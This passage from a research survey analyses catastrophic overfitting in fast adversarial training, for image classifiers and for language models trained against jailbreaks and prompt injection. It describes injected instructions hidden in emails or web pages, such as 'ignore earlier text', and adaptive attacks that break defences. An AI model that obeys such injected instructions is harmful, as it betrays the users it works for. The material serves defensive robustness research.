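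The step differs from the usual one-step attacks on images because it moves every value of the embedding by the same amount, as FGSM does, but has an L2 limit. If an embedding has 2,048 values, a step of ε per value has a length of about 45ε, and the projection then shortens it to ε without changing its FGSM direction. As with L∞ steps on images, that direction is inefficient when the gradient is concentrated in a few values.

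The embedding perturbation limits here are not obviously too small for catastrophic overfitting. They are mostly 5% to 10% of an embedding's length. For comparison, an FGSM step at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 moves an image with every value at 0.5 by about 6% of its Euclidean length of 27.7. Pixels and embeddings play very different roles, so this comparison only shows that the relative sizes are similar.

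### Why embedding robustness could carry over to prompts

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give a theoretical reason to expect robustness to transfer from embedding attacks to jailbreak suffixes. They study a simplified transformer that does linear regression. Its prompt lists labelled examples that follow an unknown linear rule, and it has to predict the label of a new input. During training, the attacker shifts each example's embedding by a vector of length at most ε. At test time, the attacker instead changes the inputs of the last few examples, which stand in for a jailbreak suffix.

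Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the model's error under the suffix attack. The bound falls as ε grows, and it depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. If it stretches one direction tenfold, an input change of 0.1 becomes an embedding change of 1, which may be far outside the limit used in training. The bound is lower when the singular values are neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on the variance of the singular values to CAT, and they report a better balance between robustness and usefulness across six language models and six jailbreak attacks.

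This theory addresses transfer. Its theorem does not apply to catastrophic overfitting, because the training objective assumes that the attacker finds the worst embedding change within the limit, and catastrophic overfitting starts when a low-compute attack stops finding it. The simplified model also leaves out much of what makes a real language model's loss uneven.

### Giving more weight to the hardest examples

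Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the embedding attack unchanged but change how training averages the losses. Their method, WARDEN, minimises the highest average loss that any near-equal weighting of the examples can produce. In practice, each example receives a weight proportional to exp(loss/c), where training adjusts c. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the weights are 12% and 88% when c = 1, and 45% and 55% when c = 10.

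WARDEN helped most where the original method left many weaknesses. On Mistral-7B, it cut the average success rate over four kinds of text attack from 44.1% to 20.6% with CAPO, and from 10.0% to 5.6% with CAT. On Llama-3-8B, one version reduced the success rate to zero, but the model answered only 65% of harmless requests. Another version kept the model's usefulness and lowered the success rate from 6.25% to 4.5%.

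Zhang and colleagues tested text attacks, so these gains measure transfer from embedding-space training to these attacks. Reweighting would be a poor defence against a collapse because it relies on the losses that the training attack finds, and those losses stay low in a collapsed network. WARDEN would therefore not give the vulnerable inputs more weight.

### Continuous training against prompt injection

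The most direct negative result comes from a different security problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page. The model should ignore those instructions and complete the user's task, so a fixed refusal is the wrong response. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, tried continuous adversarial training for this problem on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before choosing a text-based search that takes more compute.

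They inserted ten adjustable embeddings into each injection, starting from the embeddings of common words, and optimised them for five or ten steps to make the model follow the injection. Then they updated the model with DPO. The table compares three placements of the ten embeddings with a baseline trained on fixed text attacks. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Training attack | Steps | Attack success | MMLU-Pro score |
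|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | none | 98.1% | 46.5% |
| Fixed text | none | 1.8% | 46.7% |
| Embeddings at random positions | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% |
| Embeddings at random positions | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% |
| Embeddings between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% |
| Embeddings between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% |
| Embeddings at the end | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% |
| Embeddings at the end | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% |

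All six continuous configurations were less secure than the fixed-text baseline. Ten steps gave better security than five in each position, but much lower general ability. With 9,160 test cases, even the gap between 2.2% and 1.8% is slightly larger than sampling error would explain, although another training run might change it.

However, the comparison favours the baseline, because the test used fixed text attacks similar to those in the baseline's training, such as instructions to ignore earlier text. The baseline has the same scores as Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence. Adaptive attacks, which search for a successful injection, broke Meta-SecAlign in 84.6% to 95.1% of cases, so the baseline's low 1.8% is a sign of overfitting to weak attacks. Chen and colleagues did not report adaptive attacks on the continuously trained models, so those models could be better or worse than the baseline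 against such attacks.

Like a collapsed classifier, Meta-SecAlign withstands the attacks it trained on and fails against stronger, adaptive ones. But its training attacks came from a template instead of a search against the current model. The adaptive attacks also almost always succeeded on the original model, so Meta-SecAlign probably never had any resistance to them that it could lose in a collapse.

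The loss may also have limited the performance of the continuous configurations. Chen and colleagues argue that DPO is unsuitable for this problem because it keeps the model close to the undefended one on injected inputs, where the undefended model is insecure. Their loss, SecPO, compares the model with the undefended one's behaviour on the clean input, as CAPO does. They did not combine SecPO with embedding attacks, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of a weak attack from that of an unsuitable loss.

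They do provide a curve over training for their text-based method, which makes 240 attempts to find a successful injection for every example. With the SecPO loss, this search rarely found an effective injection after about 30 training steps. A collapsed network would also defeat its training attack, but attacks not used in training succeeded against the finished model in only 7.0% to 12.3% of cases, so the resistance was largely real. Training took 18 hours on 16 high-end H200 graphics processors.

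### Attacks on deeper layers

In latent adversarial training, Casper and colleagues perturb the activations of a hidden layer instead of the input embeddings. Their attack is untargeted, while a later version by Sheshadri and colleagues looks for perturbations that lead to a particular harmful behaviour.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) replaces the per-prompt search by training parts of the network against each other. The middle third of the layers is trained to give harmful instructions the same internal representation as instructions the model would refuse. The first third is then trained to find new representations that restore the harmful behaviour, and both phases are repeated. Because this attacker changes weights, its strength is not limited by a small number of gradient steps per prompt, but it could still settle on a narrow set of strategies.

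Easley and Farquhar's evaluation includes the kind of attack needed to test for collapse. They used an embedding-space attack as an upper limit on what a token-based attacker could achieve, and varied the share of each embedding that the attacker controlled. Their method blocked more attacks when the attacker controlled the whole embedding than the other defences did when the attacker controlled 1/32 of it. They did not test CAT or CAPO, and these results are for finished models.

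### Short fine-tuning and training from scratch

Language-model experiments may also be too short to show a collapse. CAPO makes 360 weight updates and CAT makes 780. Pan's FGSM run on CIFAR-10 collapsed only after about 7,800 updates, assuming batches of 128 images. Once it began, the collapse took no more than 360 updates, but a stable run of that length is weak evidence that longer training would remain stable.

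An image classifier trained from scratch has to learn its task and become robust at the same time, whereas a chat model already understands language and refuses many harmful requests, so CAT mainly extends those refusals to changed prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues also use LoRA, which trains only small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. This restricts how the network can change and may make a collapse less likely.

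Pretraining alone probably does not prevent catastrophic overfitting, since Mehouachi and Jabari's ImageNet classifier had almost no robustness after FGSM fine-tuning. The segmentation results suggest that a pretrained network helps most if it is already robust. Chat models are not, as GCG's success against the original Gemma and Mistral-7B shows.

### An experiment that would settle it

Xhonneux and colleagues tested strong embedding attacks only on finished models, and Chen and colleagues evaluated their continuous runs only on fixed text. Neither group reported how robustness to weak and strong embedding attacks changed during a single training run, which is needed to show collapse.

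A suitable experiment would train Gemma with one-step CAPO and ten-step CAPO, using several random seeds, several values of ε and many more than 360 updates. Every 20 updates, it would measure four things on both training and held-out requests: the success of the one-step training attack, the success of a 100-step embedding attack at the same ε, the success of PAIR, and the share of harmless requests that the model answers. The results would separate the possible failures:

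| Pattern during training | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| One-step attack keeps failing, while the 100-step attack fails at first and then suddenly succeeds | Collapse |
| 100-step attack succeeds throughout | Weak defence |
| Both embedding attacks fail, but PAIR succeeds | Poor transfer |
| All attacks fail, and the model stops answering harmless requests | Excess refusals |

This would take a manageable amount of compute. A 100-step attack on 40 requests takes 8,000 passes, so 18 checks over 360 updates would take 144,000. One-step CAPO training of that length takes about 138,000 passes, so the checks would roughly double the total compute, which would still be far less than R2D2 uses.

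CAT changes the embeddings of only harmful prompts, so a model could learn to refuse whenever it detects an embedding change, much as He and colleagues' image classifiers learned to read the label from the FGSM perturbation. A further test would be to add the same kind of change to harmless prompts, which a model relying on this shortcut would refuse. CAT's success against GCG suggests that its models learned more than the shortcut, because GCG's prompts consist of real tokens with unchanged embeddings. One-step training could still make the shortcut easier to learn, since a single step produces more uniform changes than ten.

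## Which explanations reach beyond the case they were built on?

Several explanations of catastrophic overfitting are each tied to one threat model. Gradient concentration depends on the gap between L2 and L∞ steps, overfitting to sparsity concerns L1 attacks that change few values, and the rough loss landscape explanation mainly concerns L0 attacks. Five recent explanations are not stated for a particular norm, so in principle they could cover every case. But their experiments are much narrower, mostly training small image classifiers with single-step L∞ attacks.

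| Explanation | What goes wrong | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weight drift | The weights move in directions that barely change the training loss | L∞ at 8/255, one step |
| Mixed Hessian | Small weight updates change the input gradient too much | One-step and multi-step training |
| Trigger overfitting | The network reads the label from the perturbation | L∞ at 16/255, one step |
| Epsilon overfitting | The network resists only perturbations of certain sizes and directions | L∞ at 8/255, one step |
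| Over-memorization | The network suddenly becomes very confident on some training images | Ordinary and adversarial training |

### Weight drift

Pan looks for the failure in the weights. Many training protocols keep an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights because averaged networks often perform better on new data. In Pan's runs, each update combined 99.95% of the old average with 0.05% of the current weights. When plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 collapsed, the averaged network kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout.

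Pan then examined the path between the averaged weights w̄ and the current weights w:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄)

For 12 pairs of checkpoints, Pan moved along the path from one checkpoint (α = 0) to the other (α = 1), regenerating the FGSM examples at each point and measuring training loss and PGD-10 accuracy. On the paths that led to collapsed weights, the loss changed by at most 7.5%, while PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77%, mostly after α reached 0.6 to 0.8. Pan calls such a direction blind because moving along it greatly reduces robustness with little effect on the training loss.

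Three informal propositions turn this measurement into an explanation:

1. Gradient descent exerts almost no force along a blind direction, so noise in the gradients moves the weights along it and nothing pulls them back.
2. If this drift has no persistent bias, averaging over T updates shrinks its squared size in proportion to 1/T, while the squared drift of the current weights grows in proportion to T.
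3. Replacing the current weights with their average therefore restores robustness at little cost to the training loss.

The second proposition is doubtful as stated. A drift whose squared size grows in proportion to T is a random walk, and the squared size of a random walk's plain average also grows, about a third as fast. A drift that fluctuates around a fixed point does average out, but then the current weights don't move steadily away either. The averaged network's survival is also weak evidence that the drift is unbiased, because 100 new batches make up only about 5% of the average. The averaged network would therefore survive a 75-batch collapse even if a strong force had pushed the weights.

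In longer training records, weight averaging sometimes only delays the collapse. Pan found 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs in the training curves that Pan and Yao released with their benchmark. The averaged network collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights in four of these runs and did not collapse in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, it collapsed 1 to 29 epochs after the current weights in all nine runs that could be checked.

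The 7.5% change is also larger than it looks. Pan's protocol uses softened labels. If these spread 0.4 of the probability evenly over all ten classes, the loss can't fall below 1.44, and a network that gives every class equal probability has a loss of 2.30. At a loss of 1.9, a 7.5% change covers about a sixth of the range between those values. The path also starts at the averaged weights just before the collapse, not the current weights. Averaging may already have lowered the loss, so the collapse could have reduced the current network's training loss without bringing it below the averaged network's.

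### Resetting the weights

Pan tested the third proposition with a guard that checks PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images after every epoch. If accuracy is more than eight points below its best so far, the guard resets the weights to their average. Pan added it to a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, two of four unguarded runs collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. None of the four guarded runs collapsed, and their accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%.

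The per-seed results are less impressive, because only one of the four guarded runs triggered a reset. The other seed that had collapsed without the guard survived with no reset, so the guard can't have rescued it. Pan notes that adding measurements to a run alters its random numbers and can change which seeds collapse. This probably explains why that seed survived.

The run on the remaining seed finished at 50.61% with a threshold of eight points. With a threshold of ten, the reset came one epoch later, after the average had begun to deteriorate, and the run finished at 7.94%. Resetting at a fixed epoch, without any detector, gave 49.99%. The reset works in at least one case, but four stable runs are a small sample, and Pan calculates that they are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The guard never acted in the four runs on CIFAR-100 or the three on Tiny ImageNet, so those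 results don't test the drift account.

Resetting did not fix plain FGSM training. With the guard, it reached 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as the 37.28% the benchmark got by averaging weights and keeping the best checkpoint. With no cap on resets, the guard triggered 68 of them in 100 epochs. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in how the weights drift during plain FGSM training, which pulls the average along with the current weights.

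This is awkward for the theory, since Pan measured the blind path in plain FGSM training. Noise can't produce a persistent bias, so some force must push the weights towards collapse there. The drift account explains why nothing stops the weights once they start moving, but not what moves them in this case.

Pan did not test other norms, segmentation or language models, so extending the explanation to them is a prediction. The easiest test would be ten-step SLIDE training under an L1 limit. If the explanation extends to that case, the averaged network should stay robust while the current one collapses, and the path between them should be flat for SLIDE and steep for L1-APGD.

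The L0 results fit less well because clean accuracy fluctuated sharply during training, whereas Pan describes a collapse in which it improves. That description does not always hold under L∞ either. Teymourian and colleagues found that FGSM training ended with 36.54% clean accuracy on PathMNIST and 15.98% on ImageNet-100, with almost no robustness on either.

For language models, the same average would change too slowly for the test to be useful. After CAPO's 360 updates, about 84% of it would still consist of the original weights, so resetting to it would mostly restore the original chat model, which was not robust. The test also needs a run known to be robust before it failed, and segmentation has no such run.

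### The mixed Hessian

*A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, attributes the collapse to rapid growth of the mixed Hessian. This matrix, M, contains second derivatives of the loss, each taken once with respect to an input value and once with respect to a weight:

Mⱼₖ = ∂²ℓ / ∂xⱼ∂θₖ

Let M be the matrix of mixed second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input and the weights. If the weights change by Δθ, the input gradient changes by about MΔθ. If the input changes by δ, the weight gradient changes by about Mᵀδ. The attack therefore affects the weight update, which in turn affects the next attack.

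A short calculation shows how this loop could become unstable. Gradient descent with learning rate η, trained on an FGSM example, adds this term to the input gradient g:

−ηε · M Mᵀ sign(g)

The term reduces the gradient along the attack direction, as adversarial training is supposed to, but the update can overshoot if M is large. With one input value and one weight, g = 0.02, η = 0.1 and ε = 8/255, and ignoring the part of the update that doesn't depend on the attack, the gradient falls to about 0.017 if M = 1 and to about −0.008 if M = 3. When the gradient changes sign, the next FGSM step goes in the opposite direction from the one the network has just trained on.

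Tripling M made the correction nine times as large, so moderate growth in M could have an abrupt effect. This picture is simplified, since real networks have millions of weights whose updates can partly cancel. It also doesn't explain why M grows.

Pan's measurements are consistent with a system that becomes more sensitive before it fails. In the last 3,000 batches before the collapse, the variance of the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions grew by a factor of 150 to 280, and the correlation between successive cosine values rose from about 0.7 to 0.88. Both changes are typical of a system close to a tipping point. Pan saw them in only two runs and did not measure the mixed Hessian, so other causes are possible.

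The proposed remedy is a penalty based on KL divergence, which TRADES also uses. *A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* reports that one-step training with this penalty matches or exceeds the robustness of multi-step training.

There is a mathematical reason why such a penalty could help, at least if it compares a network's outputs on nearby inputs, as TRADES does. Let J_x and J_θ be the derivatives of the output scores with respect to the input and the weights, p the predicted probabilities, and F = diag(p) − ppᵀ. Then the mixed Hessian of the classification loss is

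M = J_xᵀ F J_θ + terms that vanish when the prediction matches the label

and the KL divergence between the outputs at x and x + δ is about ½ δᵀ J_xᵀ F J_x δ. Both contain J_x and F. A small KL penalty means that the outputs are insensitive to the input along δ, and this also shrinks the main part of M.

Adding the penalty to multi-step training raised robustness further, which the paper takes as a sign that stabilising the mixed Hessian is a general principle. The gain is good evidence that the penalty is useful, but it doesn't show that multi-step training was close to collapse, because penalties of this kind can also improve an ordinary weak defence. KL terms don't guarantee stability either, as the unstable TRADES runs on CIFAR-100 showed.

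The paper claims only that its account generalizes across numbers of attack steps, so applying it to other norms is an extrapolation. Since the attack changes the weight gradient by about Mᵀδ, longer perturbations can disturb training more, even if M stays the same. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, L2 perturbations are the shortest and L0 perturbations can be the longest, so by this measure L0 training is the most prone to instability and L2 training the least.

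The account also connects directly to the rough L0 loss that Zhong and colleagues described. Their bound contains a constant that limits how fast the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights change with the input, and so limits mixed second derivatives. The matrix of mixed second derivatives also exists for embedding attacks on language models, because embeddings are continuous inputs, but nobody has reported measuring it there or in segmentation training.

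### Curvature that depends on the attack

The mixed Hessian also affects the curvature of the loss that adversarial training minimises. Let δ*(θ) be the worst perturbation for weights θ. Where it varies smoothly, the second derivative of the adversarial loss is

∂²ℓ/∂θ² + Mᵀ · ∂δ*/∂θ

Ordinary training has only the first term. The added term is large if the mixed Hessian is large or the worst perturbation shifts quickly as the weights change.

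*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) provides indirect evidence that the attack's dependence on the weights matters. It trains networks on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and tracks sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix with respect to the weights. Sharpness rose steadily at first, as in ordinary training, and then oscillated, but its overall course differed markedly from ordinary training.

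The researchers then replaced the attack with small random perturbations that changed at every iteration, and the ordinary pattern returned. This fits the formula, because the added term disappears when the perturbations don't depend on the weights. But the experiment tracked sharpness and used a squared-error loss, so it is only indirect evidence about a sudden loss of robustness under ordinary cross-entropy training.

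### Trigger overfitting

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and gives them a chosen label. The trained network classifies other images normally but predicts the chosen label whenever the trigger appears.

In a related technique, researchers make data "unlearnable" by adding patterns to every training image while keeping the correct labels. A network trained on these images learns to recognise the patterns and performs badly on clean images. Zhao and colleagues regard catastrophic overfitting as a weak form of this problem, in which the network can identify the label from the FGSM perturbation.

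This idea is close to the self-fitting account of He and colleagues, and their random-label experiment remains the most direct evidence for it. Zhao and colleagues intervene in training by keeping a running average of the FGSM directions for each class and rewarding the network when the direction for an image differs from its class average. If the network relies on a pattern common to each class, this should make the pattern harder to use.

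They tried it with random-start FGSM and with FGSM-MEP, which starts each attack from an average of perturbations in earlier epochs. These are the final results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18:

| Training | Clean images | FGSM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% |
| With the class-pattern penalty | 73.34% | 44.15% | 14.76% |
| FGSM-MEP | 88.07% | 80.03% | 0.08% |
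| With the class-pattern penalty | 59.69% | 42.02% | 22.19% |

The penalty prevented the collapse in both methods, and on CIFAR-100. This supports the trigger explanation, but moving each perturbation away from its class average also makes perturbations more varied, which could be what prevented the collapse. A control that pushed perturbations away from an arbitrary fixed direction would show whether the class information matters.

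Other measurements fit the account poorly. A trigger that reveals the label should differ between classes. Zhao and colleagues found that the FGSM directions of the classes differed clearly in a stable network at epoch 5 but overlapped almost completely after the collapse. They conclude that a separate path inside the network has taken over the input gradient, and that class-specific patterns make up only a small part of the perturbations in the FGSM-MEP network.

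Zhao and colleagues also found that FGSM perturbations for images of the same class were less alike than PGD perturbations, although the network's predictions on them were more alike. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that FGSM causes the collapse by restricting the attack's directions. They suggest that PGD perturbations may be more similar because they capture real features of a class. If so, similarity alone can't identify what triggers the collapse.

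### Remedies that transfer between the two problems

If the collapse resembles a backdoor, methods for removing backdoors should repair it. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned collapsed networks for one epoch on clean images and then resumed FGSM training. Fine-tuning all the weights left all three runs stable, with final AutoAttack accuracies of 15.11% for random-start FGSM and 20.15% for FGSM-MEP at ε = 16/255. Fine-tuning only some layers failed in all three random-start runs. They report that the collapse tends to return even after a successful repair.

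They designed a longer-lasting remedy after seeing that collapsed networks contain some unusually large weights. For each layer, they compute the average absolute weight w̄ and penalise each weight w by about

exp(|w − w̄|/w̄ − 10) · |w − w̄|

The exponential barely penalizes ordinary weights. With w̄ = 0.01, the factor is about 0.0003 for a weight of 0.03 and about 55 for a weight of 0.15. All three runs of each method stayed stable with this penalty, and AutoAttack accuracy was 15.70% for random-start FGSM and 22.21% for FGSM-MEP. A standard L2 penalty on the weights failed, and clipping large weights was unstable. However, NuAT reached 18.06%, higher than random-start FGSM with the exponential penalty.

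The same penalty also helped against unlearnable data. Zhao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images with a different added pattern for each class, then measured accuracy on clean images:

| Training method | Pattern of size 4/255 | Pattern of size 6/255 | Pattern of size 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.50% | 10.05% | 9.85% |
| Ordinary training with the weight penalty | 86.71% | 86.48% | 46.57% |
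| Adversarial training | 86.95% | 86.89% | 86.32% |

At the two smaller sizes, the penalty worked nearly as well as adversarial training and took 15.5 minutes instead of 36.8. At 8/255 it lost much of its effect. Zhao and colleagues explain that stronger patterns let a network link the pattern directly to the label without unusually large weights. So the transfer is partial, and large weights are at most one way for a network to learn this shortcut.

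Other results also suggest that the shortcut is hard to locate in the weights. In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) trace the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts" and report that removing them partly restored robustness. Their remedy perturbs the weights during training, by different amounts in different layers. Pan reset the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most to their values before the collapse. This raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. Removing a few weights or channels can therefore disrupt the shortcut, but much of the damage lies elsewhere in the network.

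Zhao and colleagues tested only L∞ attacks in these experiments, so it is unclear whether the trigger account applies to other cases. The closest evidence under another norm comes from Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, who induced a collapse under an L2 limit by adding class patterns to the images. But those patterns were part of the data, while the trigger account concerns patterns that the attack creates.

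The random-label test would show whether the account holds under L0 and L1, and it is as easy to run there as under L∞.

In segmentation, a trigger would have to encode a separate label for every pixel, so the shortcut seems harder to learn, though local patterns might encode the labels. A language model trained with CAT has an easier shortcut because it can refuse whenever it detects changed embeddings. No published work has tested either prediction.

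### Epsilon overfitting

Unlike the trigger account, epsilon overfitting concerns the size and direction of the perturbation and does not require it to reveal the label. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-Step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) had earlier linked the collapse to training only on perturbations of maximum size while ignoring smaller ones in the same direction. Teymourian and colleagues generalize this, claiming that large, fixed steps with little variety let a network lower its loss only in the narrow regions that the attack reaches.

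A collapsed network was tested with FGSM steps of many sizes, including negative ones, which move the image against the usual attack direction. Accuracy was low at 2/255 and high at 6/255, but high at −2/255 and low at −6/255. The loss thus rises and falls along the FGSM direction on both sides of the image.

Their remedy, SORA, estimates how far the attack should go before the loss starts to fall. Along the FGSM direction p = sign(g), a second-order approximation of the loss is

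ℓ(x + αp) ≈ ℓ(x) + α‖g‖₁ + ½α² pᵀHp

where H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. Suppose the attack has taken a step of size α and found the gradient g′ there. This gives an estimate of the curvature, and if the loss bends downwards, its highest point is at

α* = α / (1 − pᵀg′/‖g‖₁)

For the earlier example m(t) = 1 − 5t + 5t², the loss is the negative of the margin. The slope of the loss is 5 at the unaltered image and −5 after the full FGSM step, so the ratio pᵀg′/‖g‖₁ is −1 and α* is half the full step, which is exactly where the margin is lowest.

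SORA replaces α in the numerator with the constant 0.02 (about 5/255) and caps the result at 2ε. It uses a running average of the ratio from earlier batches, so it needs no extra gradient computation. Each colour value then moves by a random amount between zero and α*.

At ε = 8/255, these settings shorten the step only when the average ratio falls below about 0.68. On CIFAR-10, SORA used its maximum step almost throughout training, which suggests that its stability there came from the random start and random step sizes, while the curvature estimate contributed little. On PathMNIST, the estimate kept changing the step size. Teymourian and colleagues removed parts of the method on that dataset:

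| Version | Clean images | FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SORA | 84.69% | 57.51% | 45.56% |
| Without random sampling of step sizes | 85.67% | 58.89% | 45.35% |
| With a clamped step size | 86.82% | 52.02% | 34.08% |
| Without the estimated step size | 89.93% | 28.30% | 17.23% |

On this dataset, the estimated step size accounts for 28 points of PGD-10 accuracy and random sampling for only 0.2, so adapting the step size matters far more than varying it between colour values. The last version also had low accuracy under FGSM, so it looks more like a weak defence than a case of catastrophic overfitting.

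Larger training perturbations may explain another part of SORA's advantage. The random start changes each value by up to ε, the step changes it by up to 2ε, and SORA clips the result only to the valid pixel range. SORA can therefore train on perturbations well beyond the test budget, as Fast-EG-L1 does under an L1 limit.

The evidence that epsilon overfitting causes the collapse is weaker than the evidence that SORA works as a defence. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's experiments, the dip at smaller step sizes appeared only after the model lost PGD robustness, and DeepFool training collapsed without any dip. Epsilon overfitting is probably a common result of the collapse in FGSM training, and a lack of variety in the training perturbations may help start the collapse.

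The account must also change for other norms, which Teymourian and colleagues did not test. Using an interpolation test, Zhong and colleagues found that shrinking the one-step L0 perturbations did little damage, so overfitting to size can't explain the L0 failure. Overfitting to particular pixels would be a closer equivalent.

Under L1, the fixed quantity is the number of values that each step changes. SLIDE did not collapse when this was fixed at 5% of the values, so fixing it is not enough to cause collapse. One-step CAPO training of a language model does use a fixed perturbation size, because its single step always ends at the limit. Testing the trained model with shorter perturbations would reveal any dip in robustness. In segmentation, the SEA results at smaller budgets don't test for epsilon overfitting, because SEA searches for new perturbations at each budget.

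### Over-memorization

*On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting* (2023) finds the same behaviour in natural overfitting (the ordinary kind, in training without attacks), robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting. The network suddenly becomes highly confident on certain training examples and retains a persistent memory of them, after which it performs worse on new data.

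The study also finds that when a network memorises an adversarial example, it usually becomes confident on the original image too, even if it has never trained on that image. According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a thesis that covers the same work, the researchers ranked the training images by the network's loss on the unaltered versions, divided them into ten equal groups and compared the groups' average losses on adversarial examples. Images with low loss in their original form tended to have low loss after the attack as well. TRADES, which does train on unaltered images, gave the same result.

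This provides a practical way to find memorised examples without a strong attack. The proposed remedy, Distraction Over-Memorization, uses this method to keep the network from memorising those examples and aims to reduce all three kinds of overfitting. Success in all three settings would be evidence of a common behaviour, but the causes could still differ. The study does not give a detailed theory of the mechanisms.

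High confidence does not explain why the number of attack steps matters so much. Multi-step training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 often ends in robust overfitting instead of a collapse. Memorization may accompany both outcomes, but the difference between them must come from the weak training attack.

Experiments with softened labels, which discourage very confident predictions, are also evidence against confidence as the main cause. In Pan's protocol, plain FGSM training collapsed even with softened labels. Under L0, robust accuracy stayed at 0.0% with uniformly softened labels, and only labels based on the network's own predictions helped.

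Pan also followed individual held-out images through the collapse. About 16% of the initially robust images lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image. These had smaller margins at the start, with a median of 1.02 compared with 1.62 for the others. Images lost robustness in a similar order in a second training run. The loss of robustness therefore began with the images on which the network was least certain, whereas over-memorization begins with those on which it is very confident. The findings are compatible because over-memorization concerns training images and Pan's result concerns held-out ones, but a single run that tracked both would show whether the confident group changes first.

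These studies did not test L1 or L0 perturbations, segmentation, or language models. In a language model, the natural equivalent would be very high confidence in the fixed refusal on particular training prompts. This might explain excess refusals better than it explains a collapse, since a model that has memorised refusals may also refuse harmless requests with similar wording.

### Where the accounts agree and where they compete

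Most of these explanations can describe the same event at different levels. A weight update can change the input gradient so much that the next FGSM step misses the worst perturbations, which is the process the mixed Hessian describes. The network can then learn to classify the FGSM examples by a pattern in them, as in the trigger account, while the loss develops a dip at smaller step sizes. Because the training loss depends only on the FGSM examples, it no longer reverses the change in the weights.

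Over-memorization would appear in the same run as a jump in confidence on some images. Local linearity would also fall, but it may not determine whether catastrophic overfitting occurs. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) suggests, from experiments on a simple network, that keeping the loss highly linear may be enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting but is not necessary.

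The accounts disagree about what pushes the weights towards the collapse. In Pan's account, the collapse does not lower the training loss, and gradient noise carries the weights there. In the trigger and self-fitting accounts, the collapse is a shortcut that makes the training examples easier, so gradient descent moves towards it. Epsilon overfitting is similar to the shortcut accounts on this point, because the network lowers its loss in the regions that the attack reaches.

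For plain FGSM training, the evidence favours a shortcut as the cause. Accuracy on FGSM examples doubled during the collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded, a large improvement on the training task. The persistent bias that Pan found also supports this explanation. Noise is a more plausible cause in methods that penalise differences between clean and attacked outputs, because the penalty removes much of the reward for treating attacked images differently. The two causes may therefore operate in different training methods.

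Two measurements that need little computation would help separate these explanations. The first is the training loss of the current weights, recorded every few batches with ordinary rather than softened labels. A sharp fall in this loss at the start of the collapse would support the shortcut explanation, while a flat curve would support drift. The second is the difference between the weight gradients on a clean image and on its attacked version, which approximates Mᵀδ without second derivatives. If the mixed Hessian drives the collapse, this difference should grow before robust accuracy falls. Both measurements work unchanged with SLIDE under L1, Sparse-PGD under L0 and the embedding attack in CAPO.
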